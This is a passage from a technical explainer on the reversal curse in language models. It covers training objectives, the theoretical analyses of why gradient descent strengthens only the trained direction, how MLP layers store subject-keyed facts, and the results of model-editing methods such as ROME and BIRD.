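Left-to-right training failed in this way when the data included reversed copies that kept entities intact but weren't marked as reversed. The model scored 54% forward and 53% in reverse, and it made the wrong inference 44% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding special tokens around the reversed copies raised both scores to 100% and eliminated the errors. Uniform-rate masking achieved the same results without special tokens. Fixed masking rates gave erratic results here, with forward accuracies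 of 24%, 77% and 2% at rates of 15%, 40% and 85%.

On the biographies, 68% is a large improvement on zero, and training on random prediction orders directly gave a similar 72%. A perfect score was probably impossible. If the dates came from the same 67,200 possibilities that Allen-Zhu and Li used, some of the 10,000 people would share a birth date, and the best possible score would be about 93%. The 68% is still well below that, even though the model answered every forward query correctly.

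### Much smaller gains on Wikipedia

WikiReversal is the test closest to ordinary use, and the gains there are modest. Kitouni and colleagues started from 1.3 million Wikipedia passages with labelled entities and relations, and kept about 42,000 facts in which A came before B in the passage. One passage describes the Italian financier Agostino Magliani as a native of Laurino. The forward question is where Magliani was born, and the reverse question is who was born in Laurino. The researchers trained the models on all the passages and on 80% of the questions in each direction, and tested them on the remaining questions.

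Uniform-rate masking raised reversal accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9%, but forward accuracy fell from 14% to 11%. These were small models of about 100 million parameters, trained from scratch on this data alone. Mistral 7B, a pre-trained left-to-right model about 70 times larger, scored 21% forward and 5.2% in reverse after fine-tuning. Its reversal accuracy was about the same when fine-tuning began, so it seems to have learned almost nothing in that direction from the passages. Its correct reverse answers probably came from pre-training text that stated the facts in the opposite order.

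Some of the reverse queries, such as who was born in Laurino or who holds the title of Grand Ayatollah, also have several right answers. The researchers removed only the queries with more than one answer in the data set, so a model can give a right answer that is counted as wrong. This lowers the reverse scores more than the forward ones, especially for a model like Mistral, whose training data included other people who fit.

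In the main test, the two questions about a fact were either both in the training set or both held out. The researchers also split the two directions independently, so a model could often train on one question about a fact and then be tested on the opposite one. With this split, uniform-rate masking scored 66% forward and 46% in reverse, while the small left-to-right model scored 28% and 6.2%. A short question and answer states a fact much more plainly than an encyclopedia passage does, so the low scores in the main test may have more to do with extracting facts from long passages than with reversing them.

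The tests are good evidence that the training objective matters, since changing it changed reversal accuracy while the facts stayed the same. Coda-Forno and colleagues report more specifically that success depends on training the model to predict A itself. The evidence is strongest for short artificial strings and weakest for natural text, where the best method correctly answered fewer than one in twelve reverse queries in the main test.

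### The cost of predicting in every order

A model trained with uniform-rate masking has to learn far more predictions than a left-to-right model. On a ten-token sentence, a left-to-right model makes ten predictions, one for each position. With uniform-rate masking, the model may have to predict each of the ten tokens from any subset of the other nine, which makes $10\times2^9=5{,}120$ possible predictions. Each one comes up rarely, and many are very hard. Kitouni and colleagues contrast predicting one token ahead with predicting the last word of a novel from limited context.

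Their learning curves show the delay. On the biographies, forward accuracy levelled off early, while reversal accuracy was still climbing after 20,000 training steps. On WikiReversal, both were still rising after 300,000 steps. The researchers suggest that the useful splits may be too rare, in which case choosing training examples more cleverly could help a good deal.

The slowdown doesn't always occur. On the keys and values, training took about 559 minutes on eight graphics processors with either objective. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, found that uniform-rate masking needed a quarter as many training examples as next-token prediction to learn to solve mazes. On small mazes that both methods could solve, it also took half the computing time. However, looking several steps ahead helps more with mazes than with most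 text.

On general text, masked diffusion models need substantially more computation than left-to-right models. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to measure the difference in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. The usual scoring method tests a masked diffusion model on random prediction orders, which it does not use when it generates text. Under that method, the model needed 17.8 times as much computation as a left-to-right model to predict text equally well. When scored on the order it does use, it needed 12.8 times as much.

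Wang and colleagues reduced the multiple further with a more efficient architecture that processes blocks of text from left to right and fills in masked tokens within each block. It was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. But this design is less suited to reversing facts, because the model never has to predict an earlier block from a later one, and a block of four tokens will seldom contain both a name and its description.

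## Why does gradient descent strengthen only the direction it is trained on?

The way gradient descent changes a model's weights can determine how the model answers a reverse query, which the training loss alone does not. In a simple enough model, one can calculate exactly which weights change after training on a sentence such as "A is B".

Berglund and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an update on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. Altering the representation of B too would make sense, but they call the update "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A, not on any future need to predict A from B. Grosse and colleagues had suggested a related mechanism a month earlier. A transformer's lower layers represent the preceding words, and its upper layers work out the details of its predictions. Training on a sentence that begins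 with George Washington's name would then change how the lower layers represent him, while a question with his name as the answer relies on the upper layers. If the layers share no weights, changing the lower layers does not directly change the upper ones.

These were informal suggestions. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that the failure occurs in two models small enough to analyse, then looked for the same pattern in larger ones.

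### One update, worked by hand

Their simplest model reads one token and predicts the next. Each token is a fixed vector, and the only trainable weights form a square matrix $\Theta$. The score, or logit, of token $y$ after token $x$ is $x^\top\Theta y$, which is linear in each of the two vectors (hence the name "bilinear model"). Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities:

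$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(x^\top\Theta y)}{\sum_{v}\exp(x^\top\Theta v)}$$

The loss on the pair $(x,y)$ is $-\log p(y\mid x)$, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta\Theta=\eta\,x\,(y-\bar y)^\top,\qquad \bar y=\sum_v p(v\mid x)\,v$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. The factor $x$ determines which inputs the step affects. The factor $y-\bar y$ determines which predictions gain and which lose, and it shrinks to zero once the model predicts $y$ with certainty.

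Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens: Abara, Harbour, Morrow and Vell. Each is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. $\Theta$ is then just a table of logits, with a row for each input and a column for each possible next token. If every entry starts at zero, every probability is 0.25. One step of size 1 on the sequence "Abara Harbour" produces this table:

| Input | Abara next | Harbour next | Morrow next | Vell next |
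|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abara | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Harbour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward probability has risen from 0.25 to about 0.48:

$$p(\text{Harbour}\mid\text{Abara})=\frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75}+3e^{-0.25}}\approx0.48$$

The reverse probability depends on the Harbour row, which is still all zeros, so $p(\text{Abara}\mid\text{Harbour})$ remains at 0.25. After ten steps, the forward probability is 0.92 and the reverse probability is still exactly 0.25.

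Zhu, Huang and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry of the weights. The link from Abara to Harbour and the link from Harbour to Abara are separate numbers, and a sentence that puts Abara first trains only the first link. Later training can also weaken the reverse link. If the model next trains on "Harbour Vell", the Harbour row changes in favour of Vell, and the probability of Abara after Harbour drops from 0.25 to 0.17.

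Gradient descent produces the asymmetry only if the matrix is free to become asymmetric. If $\Theta$ had to equal its own transpose, the two links would be the same number, and the first step would raise the forward probability to 0.36 and the reverse probability to 0.33. But such a model would reverse everything. Zhu, Huang and colleagues make this objection to a symmetric loss function, which might teach a model that has read "John is tall" to produce "tall is John". The weights could instead be restricted to respect reversal only for particular pairs of relations. However, these researchers consider it extremely hard to find and impose such a restriction in a general language model even for one pair, and there are a great many pairs.

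### When the token vectors overlap

A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be one-hot, and a step on one pair can affect others. In the bilinear model, a step on $(x,y)$ changes the logit of any token $w$ after any input $v$ by

$$\eta\,(v\cdot x)\,\big((y-\bar y)\cdot w\big)$$

For the reverse query, the input is $y$ and the correct answer is $x$, so the change is $\eta\,(y\cdot x)\,((y-\bar y)\cdot x)$, which is zero if $x$ and $y$ are orthogonal.

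Suppose instead that the four tokens are vectors of length 1 and that every pair has an inner product of 0.1. The same first step raises the forward probability to 0.45. With Harbour as the input, the logit of Abara changes by $0.1\times(-0.225)=-0.0225$, while the logit of Harbour rises by 0.0675, so the reverse probability falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.244. Because the two vectors overlap, training the model to predict Harbour after Abara also makes it slightly more likely to predict Harbour after Harbour. The update spreads the trained answer to similar inputs rather than reversing the fact. If the inner products were −0.1, the reverse probability would rise, but only to 0.257.

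These effects shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Zhu, Huang and colleagues draw the $d$ coordinates of each token vector at random with variance $1/d$, so each vector has a length close to 1. The inner product of two different vectors averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions, about 0.036 in 768 (the width of the smallest GPT-2) and 0.01 in 10,000. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the model behaves much as it does with one-hot tokens.

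*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) calls a matrix of this kind an associative memory. When the vectors are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent stores the learned pairs as a weighted sum of products, each of one input vector and one output vector. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why models forget old facts when they learn new ones. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan from Italy towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between its internal representations of the two places. Replacing Bergadena with a meaningless identifier makes both the overlap and the forgetting negligible. Here too, the new answer spreads between similar subjects, but nothing in the formula links the object back to the subject.

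The calculation also helps explain the influence estimates of Grosse and colleagues, in which passages that put the name before the office did not strengthen the link from office to name. In the bilinear model with one-hot tokens, the gradient for "Abara Harbour" is entirely in the Abara row and the gradient for the reverse query is entirely in the Harbour row, so the influence of one on the other is zero.

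### What the theorems say about the bilinear model

The formal result covers a vocabulary of $m$ random token vectors and $n$ pairs, such as authors and their books. The training data contains both orders of every pair except $(x_1,y_1)$, which appears only in the forward order. The test is to predict $x_1$ from $y_1$. Let $\mathcal L(\Theta_t)$ be the average training loss at time $t$ and $\mathcal L^{\text{rev}}(\Theta_t)=-\log p(x_1\mid y_1)$ the loss on the reverse query. The proof uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero.

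Theorem 1 holds for any small positive numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, provided that the initial weights are small and the dimension $d$ is large enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{\mathcal L^{\text{rev}}(\Theta_t)}{\mathcal L^{\text{rev}}(\Theta_0)}\ \geq\ \left(\frac{\mathcal L(\Theta_t)}{\mathcal L(\Theta_0)}\right)^{\epsilon}\quad\text{for all } t\geq0$$

For example, if $\epsilon=0.01$ and training has cut the loss to a thousandth of its initial value, the right-hand side is $0.001^{0.01}$, or about 0.93, so the reverse loss must still be at least 93% of its initial value. With 800 tokens and uniform initial predictions, the probability of the right answer could have risen from one in 800 to at most about one in 500.

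Theorem 2 turns this into a statement about how training ends. Choose any target $c$ for the training loss, however small, and any $C$ below $\log(m/2)$. If $d$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal L^{\text{rev}}(\Theta_\tau)\geq C$$

where $\tau$ is the first time that the training loss reaches $c$. In other words, the model can learn its training data as well as one likes while its reverse prediction remains close to a random guess.

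The pairs that appear in both orders do not help, however many there are, as long as the dimension is large enough for their number. The formula for a single update shows that training on one of these pairs changes the links that lead out of its own two tokens, not those that lead out of $y_1$. A person might notice that every other author-book pair works both ways and conclude that this one should too. The bilinear model cannot store that rule, because it has only a separate score for each ordered pair of tokens.

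The required dimension is enormous. The full statement of Theorem 1 asks for

$$d\ \geq\ \frac{10^6\,n^4m^2\log^4(2m)\,\log(64m^2n^2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Even with four tokens, two pairs and $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, the theorem requires about five trillion dimensions. Real models have thousands, so it doesn't apply to them directly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues report that in practice a dimension on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size is enough. They still found the reversal curse in transformers with far fewer dimensions than tokens, and most of the trained token vectors in those models were nearly orthogonal.

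### From two tokens to a transformer

The second model is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A". The arrows stand for a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". To predict the third token, the model starts from the relation token and uses attention to collect information from earlier positions. Zhu, Huang and colleagues assume that a token does not attend to itself, so the first entity always receives all the attention and the attention weights need no training.

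The rest of the calculation reduces to a matrix $Y=UW_V^\top U^\top$, where $U$ contains the token embeddings and $W_V$ combines the weights that determine what attention passes on. The entry $Y_{ij}$ is the logit of token $j$ when token $i$ is the entity in the input. For an input $(x_1,x_2)$, the prediction is

$$p(x\mid x_1,x_2)=\frac{\exp(Y_{x_1,x})}{\sum_{x'}\exp(Y_{x_1,x'})}$$

A training step on the sentence $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ changes $Y$ by $\eta\,x_1(x_3-\alpha)^\top$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ are one-hot vectors and $\alpha$ lists the predicted probabilities. Because $x_1$ is one-hot, the step changes only the first entity's row. This is the same calculation as in the four-token example, with a larger table.

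Lemma 2 follows from this. For a sentence in the training data, the logit of the correct third token keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a held-out reverse sentence, the whole row of its first entity stays at zero, because that entity has never been the input in training. Theorem 3 converts the logits to probabilities. Let $M$ be the vocabulary size, $N$ the number of training sentences, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the number of steps. Once $t$ is large enough, there is a constant $c>0$ such that

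$$p(\text{trained direction})\geq1-(M-1)\left(\frac{M\eta t}{N}\right)^{-c},\qquad p(\text{reverse direction})\leq\frac1M$$

The trained direction therefore approaches certainty while the reverse direction never does better than a uniform guess.

The same argument predicts a second failure, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues call intransitivity. If the model learns "A → B" and "B → C" in separate sentences, training strengthens the links from A to B and from B to C, but not a direct link from A to C. They prove that the probability of C stays at or below $1/M$ when the model has to go from A to C in one step. Writing out the intermediate step avoids the problem, because each step uses a link that training has strengthened. This doesn't work for a reversed fact, because the only trained link starts from A, which is the missing answer.

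The relation token $x_2$ does not appear in this model's formula for the prediction, which limits what the theorem can show. "A →" and "A ←" always produce the same answer, so the model can't learn that one arrow is the inverse of the other, however many pairs it sees in both orders. The training data includes many such pairs, supposedly for this purpose. In an ordinary transformer, the relation token's vector also reaches the output, so learning a rule about relations is at least possible. Theorem 3 shows that when the two directions are stored as separate links, training one does not strengthen the other. Whether a richer model could learn to reverse links is an empirical question.

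### The same test with 24 layers

Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore trained transformers based on GPT-2 from scratch. The main experiment used a 24-layer model and a vocabulary of 800 tokens. They randomly paired 200 entities with 200 others. For 140 of these pairs, the training data contained both "A → B" and "B ← A". For each of the other 60, it contained one order chosen at random, and the model was tested on the other order. This gave 340 training sentences and 60 test sentences.

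Averaged over ten runs, the model predicted the training sentences almost perfectly after 3,000 passes through the data. On the unseen orders, it did no better than a uniform guess, which would give the right token a probability of one in 800.

They also looked for the asymmetry directly. A deep network has no single matrix $Y$ to inspect, so they gave the trained model one entity as its entire input and recorded the logit of every possible partner. The results form four grids, with the correct partners' logits on the diagonal. For the 140 pairs trained both ways, the diagonals were large in both directions. For the other 60, the diagonal was large in the direction the model was trained on and close to zero in the other. The 24-layer network thus shows the same pattern as the hand-worked table.

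In the simple theory, the row of zeros is untouched, so the probability of the right answer stays at exactly one in 800. In the experiment, it sometimes fell below its starting value. Other tokens must have become more likely, presumably because the network's layers use the same weights for every input. The experiment's design may also contribute. When a held-out pair appears only as "A → B", the model never has to predict A, so the training loss never rewards making A likely after any input. The loss on the unseen order therefore reflects both a missing link and a bias against tokens that were never answers.

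The curse persisted in every version the researchers tested. They used vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens and models with 12 or 48 layers, removed the position information or supplied it in a different form, and froze the embeddings. The smallest tests are weak evidence, since the 20-token version had only one held-out sentence.

A related experiment put both orders in one sentence of the form "A R B ⇔ B R⁻¹ A", where R is a relation and R⁻¹ its inverse. The model had to predict the final A, and it could do this for combinations of A and B that it had not seen in training. This result is consistent with the theory, because when A is already in the context, attention can retrieve it from there and the model doesn't need a stored link from B to A.

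### Do the assumptions carry the result?

The theorems assume that every entity is a single token. This assumption keeps the row for B untouched, because a unique token that never starts a training sentence never serves as input. Ordinary names are made of pieces that also occur in other text. "Harbour" appears in many sentences that have nothing to do with a composer, and each of them trains the links from "Harbour" to other tokens. In the four-token example, this kind of training made the reverse answer less likely. Zhu, Huang and colleagues leave the theory of longer names to future work, but in their experiments the curse also appeared with entities of two or three tokens, including some that shared tokens.

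Shared tokens can help when they follow a pattern. In a version of the A-to-C experiment, every entity had two tokens, and the three members of a chain shared one of them, as in A7, B7 and C7. The model then predicted C7 from A7 without having seen a sentence linking them. The researchers did not report the equivalent test for reversal, but this result is a reason for caution about real facts, since parents and children often share a surname.

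The assumption of a fixed attention pattern seems less important. It makes no difference in a three-token sentence, where there are no competing tokens to select from. If the relation takes two tokens, attention has to pick out the entity and ignore the first relation token. Zhu, Huang and colleagues extend the proof to this case by holding attention fixed while training the other weights, and by slightly altering the update rule. They rely on earlier theoretical work for the claim that attention learns to favour the distinctive token. In both cases, attention determines which input's links the model uses, and a reverse query directs it to B, whose links to A are untrained.

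Starting from zero is mostly a convenience. In the one-hot case, a row that receives no updates keeps its initial values. A pre-trained model would start with some answers more probable than others, and training on the new fact would not change those probabilities. The probability of the correct answer would no longer be exactly $1/M$, but the model would fail for the same reason.

A more serious simplification is to treat each entry of $Y$ as a weight that training can change independently. In an actual transformer, $Y$ is a product of several matrices, and training adjusts those matrices instead, which can change what the model learns. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer models on facts such as where people live and what language they speak. The training data gave both facts for some people and only the city for others. A model with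 separate output and value matrices (the two parts of $W_V$) learned to infer the missing language, but a model that combined them into one matrix did not. So if the simplified model fails to generalize, the simplification could be the cause.

For the reversal curse, it is not. Ma and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer with separate matrices and proved that, after training on forward facts alone, the right name still has exactly the same logit as every other candidate name. Their proof keeps one-hot entities and fixed attention. It also gives the model some knowledge of inverse relations, by representing "husband" and "wife" as exactly opposite vectors, and even this doesn't help unless the training data changes as well. (Adding statements that map each name to itself is enough to change the outcome.)

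Zhu, Huang and colleagues argue that their bilinear result also covers a model that already grasps the concept of reversal, because their proof allows a pre-trained starting point. But the proof requires only that the model's initial predictions for the new pairs be close to uniform. Whatever the starting matrix contains, the next update is still $\eta\,x(y-\bar y)^\top$, and earlier training can alter it only through $\bar y$. Prior knowledge of reversal therefore could not help this model. In a deep network, the gradient for one layer depends on the weights in all the others, so earlier training can influence what else changes when the model learns a new fact. The sketch by Berglund and colleagues likewise does not exclude a model that has learned to store facts symmetrically.

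Learning what the relation words mean doesn't seem to be enough for a model to reverse a stored fact. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained small models on text about invented families that stated most relations in both directions. With 10,000 groups of people and ten differently worded paragraphs about each, a model correctly completed "A is the father of B. B is the son of" for entirely new names 95% of the time. With one paragraph per group, it was correct 13.5% of the time. Models of this type can therefore learn the inverse relation as a rule and apply it to a fact in the prompt, but they still did badly on reverse queries about facts stored in their weights.

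The clearest exception is the family-tree models in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, which were trained on every relation for 500 other families. All of them failed when weight decay was low. With more weight decay, some runs reached nearly perfect accuracy, while others trained on the same data did not. Each person in those families also appeared in several other facts, so training did change the links leading out of every name, and the shared family name narrowed the choice of answers. The isolated pairs in the theorems have neither of these features.

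## Where is a fact stored, and why can its object not call it up?

The models that Zhu, Huang and colleagues analysed store the link between two entities as a single entry in a table. A trained transformer has no such table, but researchers have traced how it recalls a fact and found that the process starts from the subject. In the facts they traced, the subject comes before the object, so in this section A is the subject and B is the object.

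*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of such a link. Suppose one neuron in an MLP layer becomes active when the model has read "Golden Gate Bridge", and one feature of the layer's output means "in San Francisco". A single large weight from the neuron to the feature then stores the fact. That weight has no effect when a question mentions only San Francisco, because the neuron stays inactive. Answering that question would take a different weight, from a neuron that responds to San Francisco.

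### From the subject to the answer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL involved in recalling facts. They used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually lowers the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle". The third run repeats the second but restores one internal vector, at one position and one layer, to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the answer depends on information in that vector.

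Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention contributions recovered only 1.6. The last token matters because a position cannot draw on later ones, so this is the first place where the whole name is available.

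Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from there to the answer by switching off parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One of their examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They found three steps:

1. The early MLP layers add attributes of the subject at its last token. When the researchers translated the vector for "Iron Man" into words, the top results included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off ten early MLP layers cut the share of such related words by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.
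2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers carries the attribute that fits the relation from the subject to the last position. Blocking this path lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

In these prompts, the MLP layers process the subject's last token before the relation has appeared, so they add many attributes at once. Attention selects among them later.

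### What a reverse query finds

Both papers traced queries that give the subject, and Geva and colleagues kept only those the model answered correctly. What happens in a failed reverse query therefore has to be inferred from their results, though the inference is fairly direct.

When a model trained on "Ruth Abara composed *Winter Harbour*" is asked to complete "*Winter Harbour* was composed by", the MLP layers add to the vector at "Harbour" whatever training has stored under the title. Once the relation reaches the last position, attention could carry over a composer's name from that vector, but the vector doesn't contain one. Training stored the title as an attribute of Abara but stored nothing about her under the title, because her name came before the title in the training sentence.

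Attention layers also store some facts. Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention extracted the answer. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, they found a head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) whose weights map a token of the subject to the attribute. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for storage in MLP layers strong. The attention mappings would not help with a reverse query, because they also lead from the subject's tokens to the attribute.

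### Why the layer cannot run backwards

Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory. The key $k_i$ is the pattern of activity in the layer's inner neurons when the model has read subject $i$, and the value $v_i$ is the vector that the layer adds in response. In the ideal case, the matrix is a sum with one term for each stored pair:

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

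If the keys have length 1 and are orthogonal, multiplying by one of them returns its value:

$$Wk_j=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)=v_j$$

If the values are orthonormal as well, there is also a way back from a value to its key, but it uses the transpose:

$$W^\top v_j=\sum_i k_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)=k_j$$

So the matrix contains the information needed to reverse the fact. However, a forward pass multiplies by $W$ and never by $W^\top$. Training uses the transpose to compute gradients for the earlier layers, but a model computes no gradients while it answers a question.

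Two dimensions are enough to show the difference. Let Abara's key be $(1,0)$ and Ida Morrow's be $(0,1)$. The value for *Winter Harbour* is $(0.6,0.8)$, and the value for a piece by Morrow is $(-0.8,0.6)$. The memory is then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ times Abara's key | $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | *Winter Harbour*, correct |
| $W^\top$ times the value for *Winter Harbour* | $(1,\ 0)$ | Abara, correct |
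| $W$ times the value for *Winter Harbour* | $(-0.28,\ 0.96)$ | Close to Morrow's key, wrong |

If the value for Morrow's piece had been $(0.8,-0.6)$, $W$ would have equalled its own transpose and worked in both directions. This symmetry would be a coincidence, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure it.

In a real layer, the last calculation isn't possible, because keys and values have different lengths. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600. The object can enter the layer only as text that the model reads, which produces its own key, $k_B$. The layer then returns $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_B)$, the values stored under keys that resemble $k_B$. Even if Abara's key overlapped with $k_B$, the layer would return her stored attributes, including the title, and not necessarily her name.

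An MLP layer can answer in both directions if it has entries for both. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs such a layer by hand. Given any two of a subject, relation and answer, it returns the third. The layer reserves three rows of each weight matrix for every pair of subject and answer, though the construction doesn't prove that this many are necessary. Training on one order doesn't create the reverse entry, even though the construction shows that the architecture can store it.

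The algebra also makes the problem look easier than it is, because the example uses one vector for both the stored value and the title. A transformer represents an entity differently when it reads the name than when it predicts it. To read "Winter Harbour", the model combines the two words at the position of the second, forming a pattern that the input weights of an MLP layer can match. To predict the name, the upper layers only have to make "Winter" likely at one position and "Harbour" likely at the next. GPT-2 uses the same token vectors at its input and output, but this doesn't make the pattern for a whole name match the signal that predicts its first word. Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to this inconsistency between the representations for reading and predicting an entity, and to entanglement between the representations of different concepts.

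### Editing a fact under its subject's key

Model editing provides a causal test of the subject-keyed account. If the model finds a fact through its subject, replacing the value stored under the subject's key should change the model's answer to the forward query but not its answer to the reverse query.

Meng and colleagues built an editor for this purpose, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first computes the subject's key $k_*$. The model reads "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and ROME averages the activity of the inner neurons at the last token of the name, in one middle MLP layer. It then searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Needle remains the same kind of thing. Finally,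 ROME changes the weights:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, including the object's, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)$, which is small unless $k$ resembles the subject's key. In the two-dimensional memory, where $C$ is the identity matrix, editing Abara's fact replaces the first column of $W$ and leaves the second unchanged.

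Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model preferred the new object to the old one on practically every editing prompt and on 96.4% of rephrased ones. They also described the edits as directional, more than a year before the reversal curse was named. The model needs separate edits for a sentence that starts with the Space Needle and one that starts with Seattle's iconic landmark.

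The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* tested this on the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that moved the tower to Rome, the model wrote as if it were there whenever the prompt named it. When a prompt was about Rome but didn't name the tower, the model brought up the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still led it to the Eiffel Tower. The Colosseum result is weak evidence, because Rome has many sights and the answer isn't wrong, but the Paris result is stronger.

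The post's other experiments suggest that edits spread to similar keys, as the formula predicts. Editing the model's association for what cheese is made from also shifted its predictions for cheddar, feta and gouda, but had no visible effect on "fromage". The results varied considerably with prompt wording.

### BAKE: thousands of edits, asked in reverse

*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing), built from 45 relations in the database Wikidata. Twenty-five of these are one-to-one, such as capital cities, or one-to-many, such as companies and the products they developed. These relations have a definite answer in reverse, so BAKE includes both an open question and a yes-or-no question in that direction. The other 20 are many-to-one or many-to-many, and for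 these BAKE has only the yes-or-no question.

Each edit combines two real facts that share a relation into a false one. For example, "Apple developed the iPhone" and "Microsoft developed Windows" become "Apple developed Windows". The open reverse question is then "Which company developed Windows?", and the yes-or-no version is "Did Apple develop Windows?" An edited model passes the open question if it gives "Apple" a higher probability than "Microsoft", so it doesn't have to produce the name unaided. The researchers removed any case that a model passed before editing, so every reverse score before editing is zero.

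Ma, Gu and colleagues tested five existing editors on four models. Two of the editors rely on gradients: ordinary fine-tuning, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn a gradient into an edit. The other three first locate the weights to change. Knowledge Neurons alters individual MLP neurons that it has linked to the fact, ROME rewrites one layer, and MEMIT spreads similar edits over several. The results for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters on the first 25 relations were typical:

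| Editor | Forward | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.72% | 0.21% | 8.18% |
| MEND | 91.10% | 0.48% | 9.81% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 46.57% | 12.70% | 36.67% |
| MEMIT | 99.85% | 0.14% | 30.10% |
| ROME | 99.70% | 0.26% | 40.78% |

In the later journal version, Xu and colleagues again found that most editing methods do badly in the reverse direction. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped somewhat, but the effect doesn't last, and a prompt has room for only a limited number of facts.

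The open question is a hard test because the new answer has to become more likely than one that the model learned in pre-training. An edit could make "Apple" much more likely and still leave it less likely than "Microsoft", so Ma, Gu and colleagues measured the probability of the new answer itself in Llama 2. On average it stayed the same or fell. The Knowledge Neurons method lowered this probability too, but it got a relatively good reverse score because it narrowed the gap between the new answer and the old one. It also failed on more than half of the forward queries.

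The yes-or-no scores are much higher, probably because a question like "Did Apple develop Windows?" names the subject and can trigger the edited entry. Some of the gain could also come from the model answering "yes" more often in general, which can't be ruled out from the score alone.

### Why BIRD helps so little

The same researchers tried to make ROME's edits work in both directions. Their method, BIRD (Bidirectionally Inversible Relationship Modeling), borrows an idea from older work on word vectors, in which the step from France to Paris is roughly the same as the step from England to London. If $R$ stands for the model's representation of a word or phrase, then $R(\text{subject})+R(\text{relation})$ should lie close to $R(\text{object})$. BIRD adds this condition to the search for the new value, once for each direction:

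$$\mathcal L_1=\lVert R(s)+R(r)-R(o^*)\rVert,\qquad \mathcal L_2=\lVert R(o^*)+R(r^{-1})-R(s)\rVert$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $o^*$ the new object, $r$ the relation and $r^{-1}$ its inverse. Two more terms, $\mathcal L_3$ and $\mathcal L_4$, have the same form but contain the old object, and BIRD pushes those distances up. The full objective adds everything to ROME's original loss $\mathcal L$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as adjustable weights:

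$$\mathcal L_{\text{final}}=\mathcal L+\alpha\big[\mathcal L_1+\mathcal L_2-\beta(\mathcal L_3+\mathcal L_4)\big]$$

BIRD scored 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points higher than ROME on yes-or-no questions across the four models and both sets of relations. On open reverse questions, it scored below 3% in every case and did slightly worse than ROME in two of the four models.

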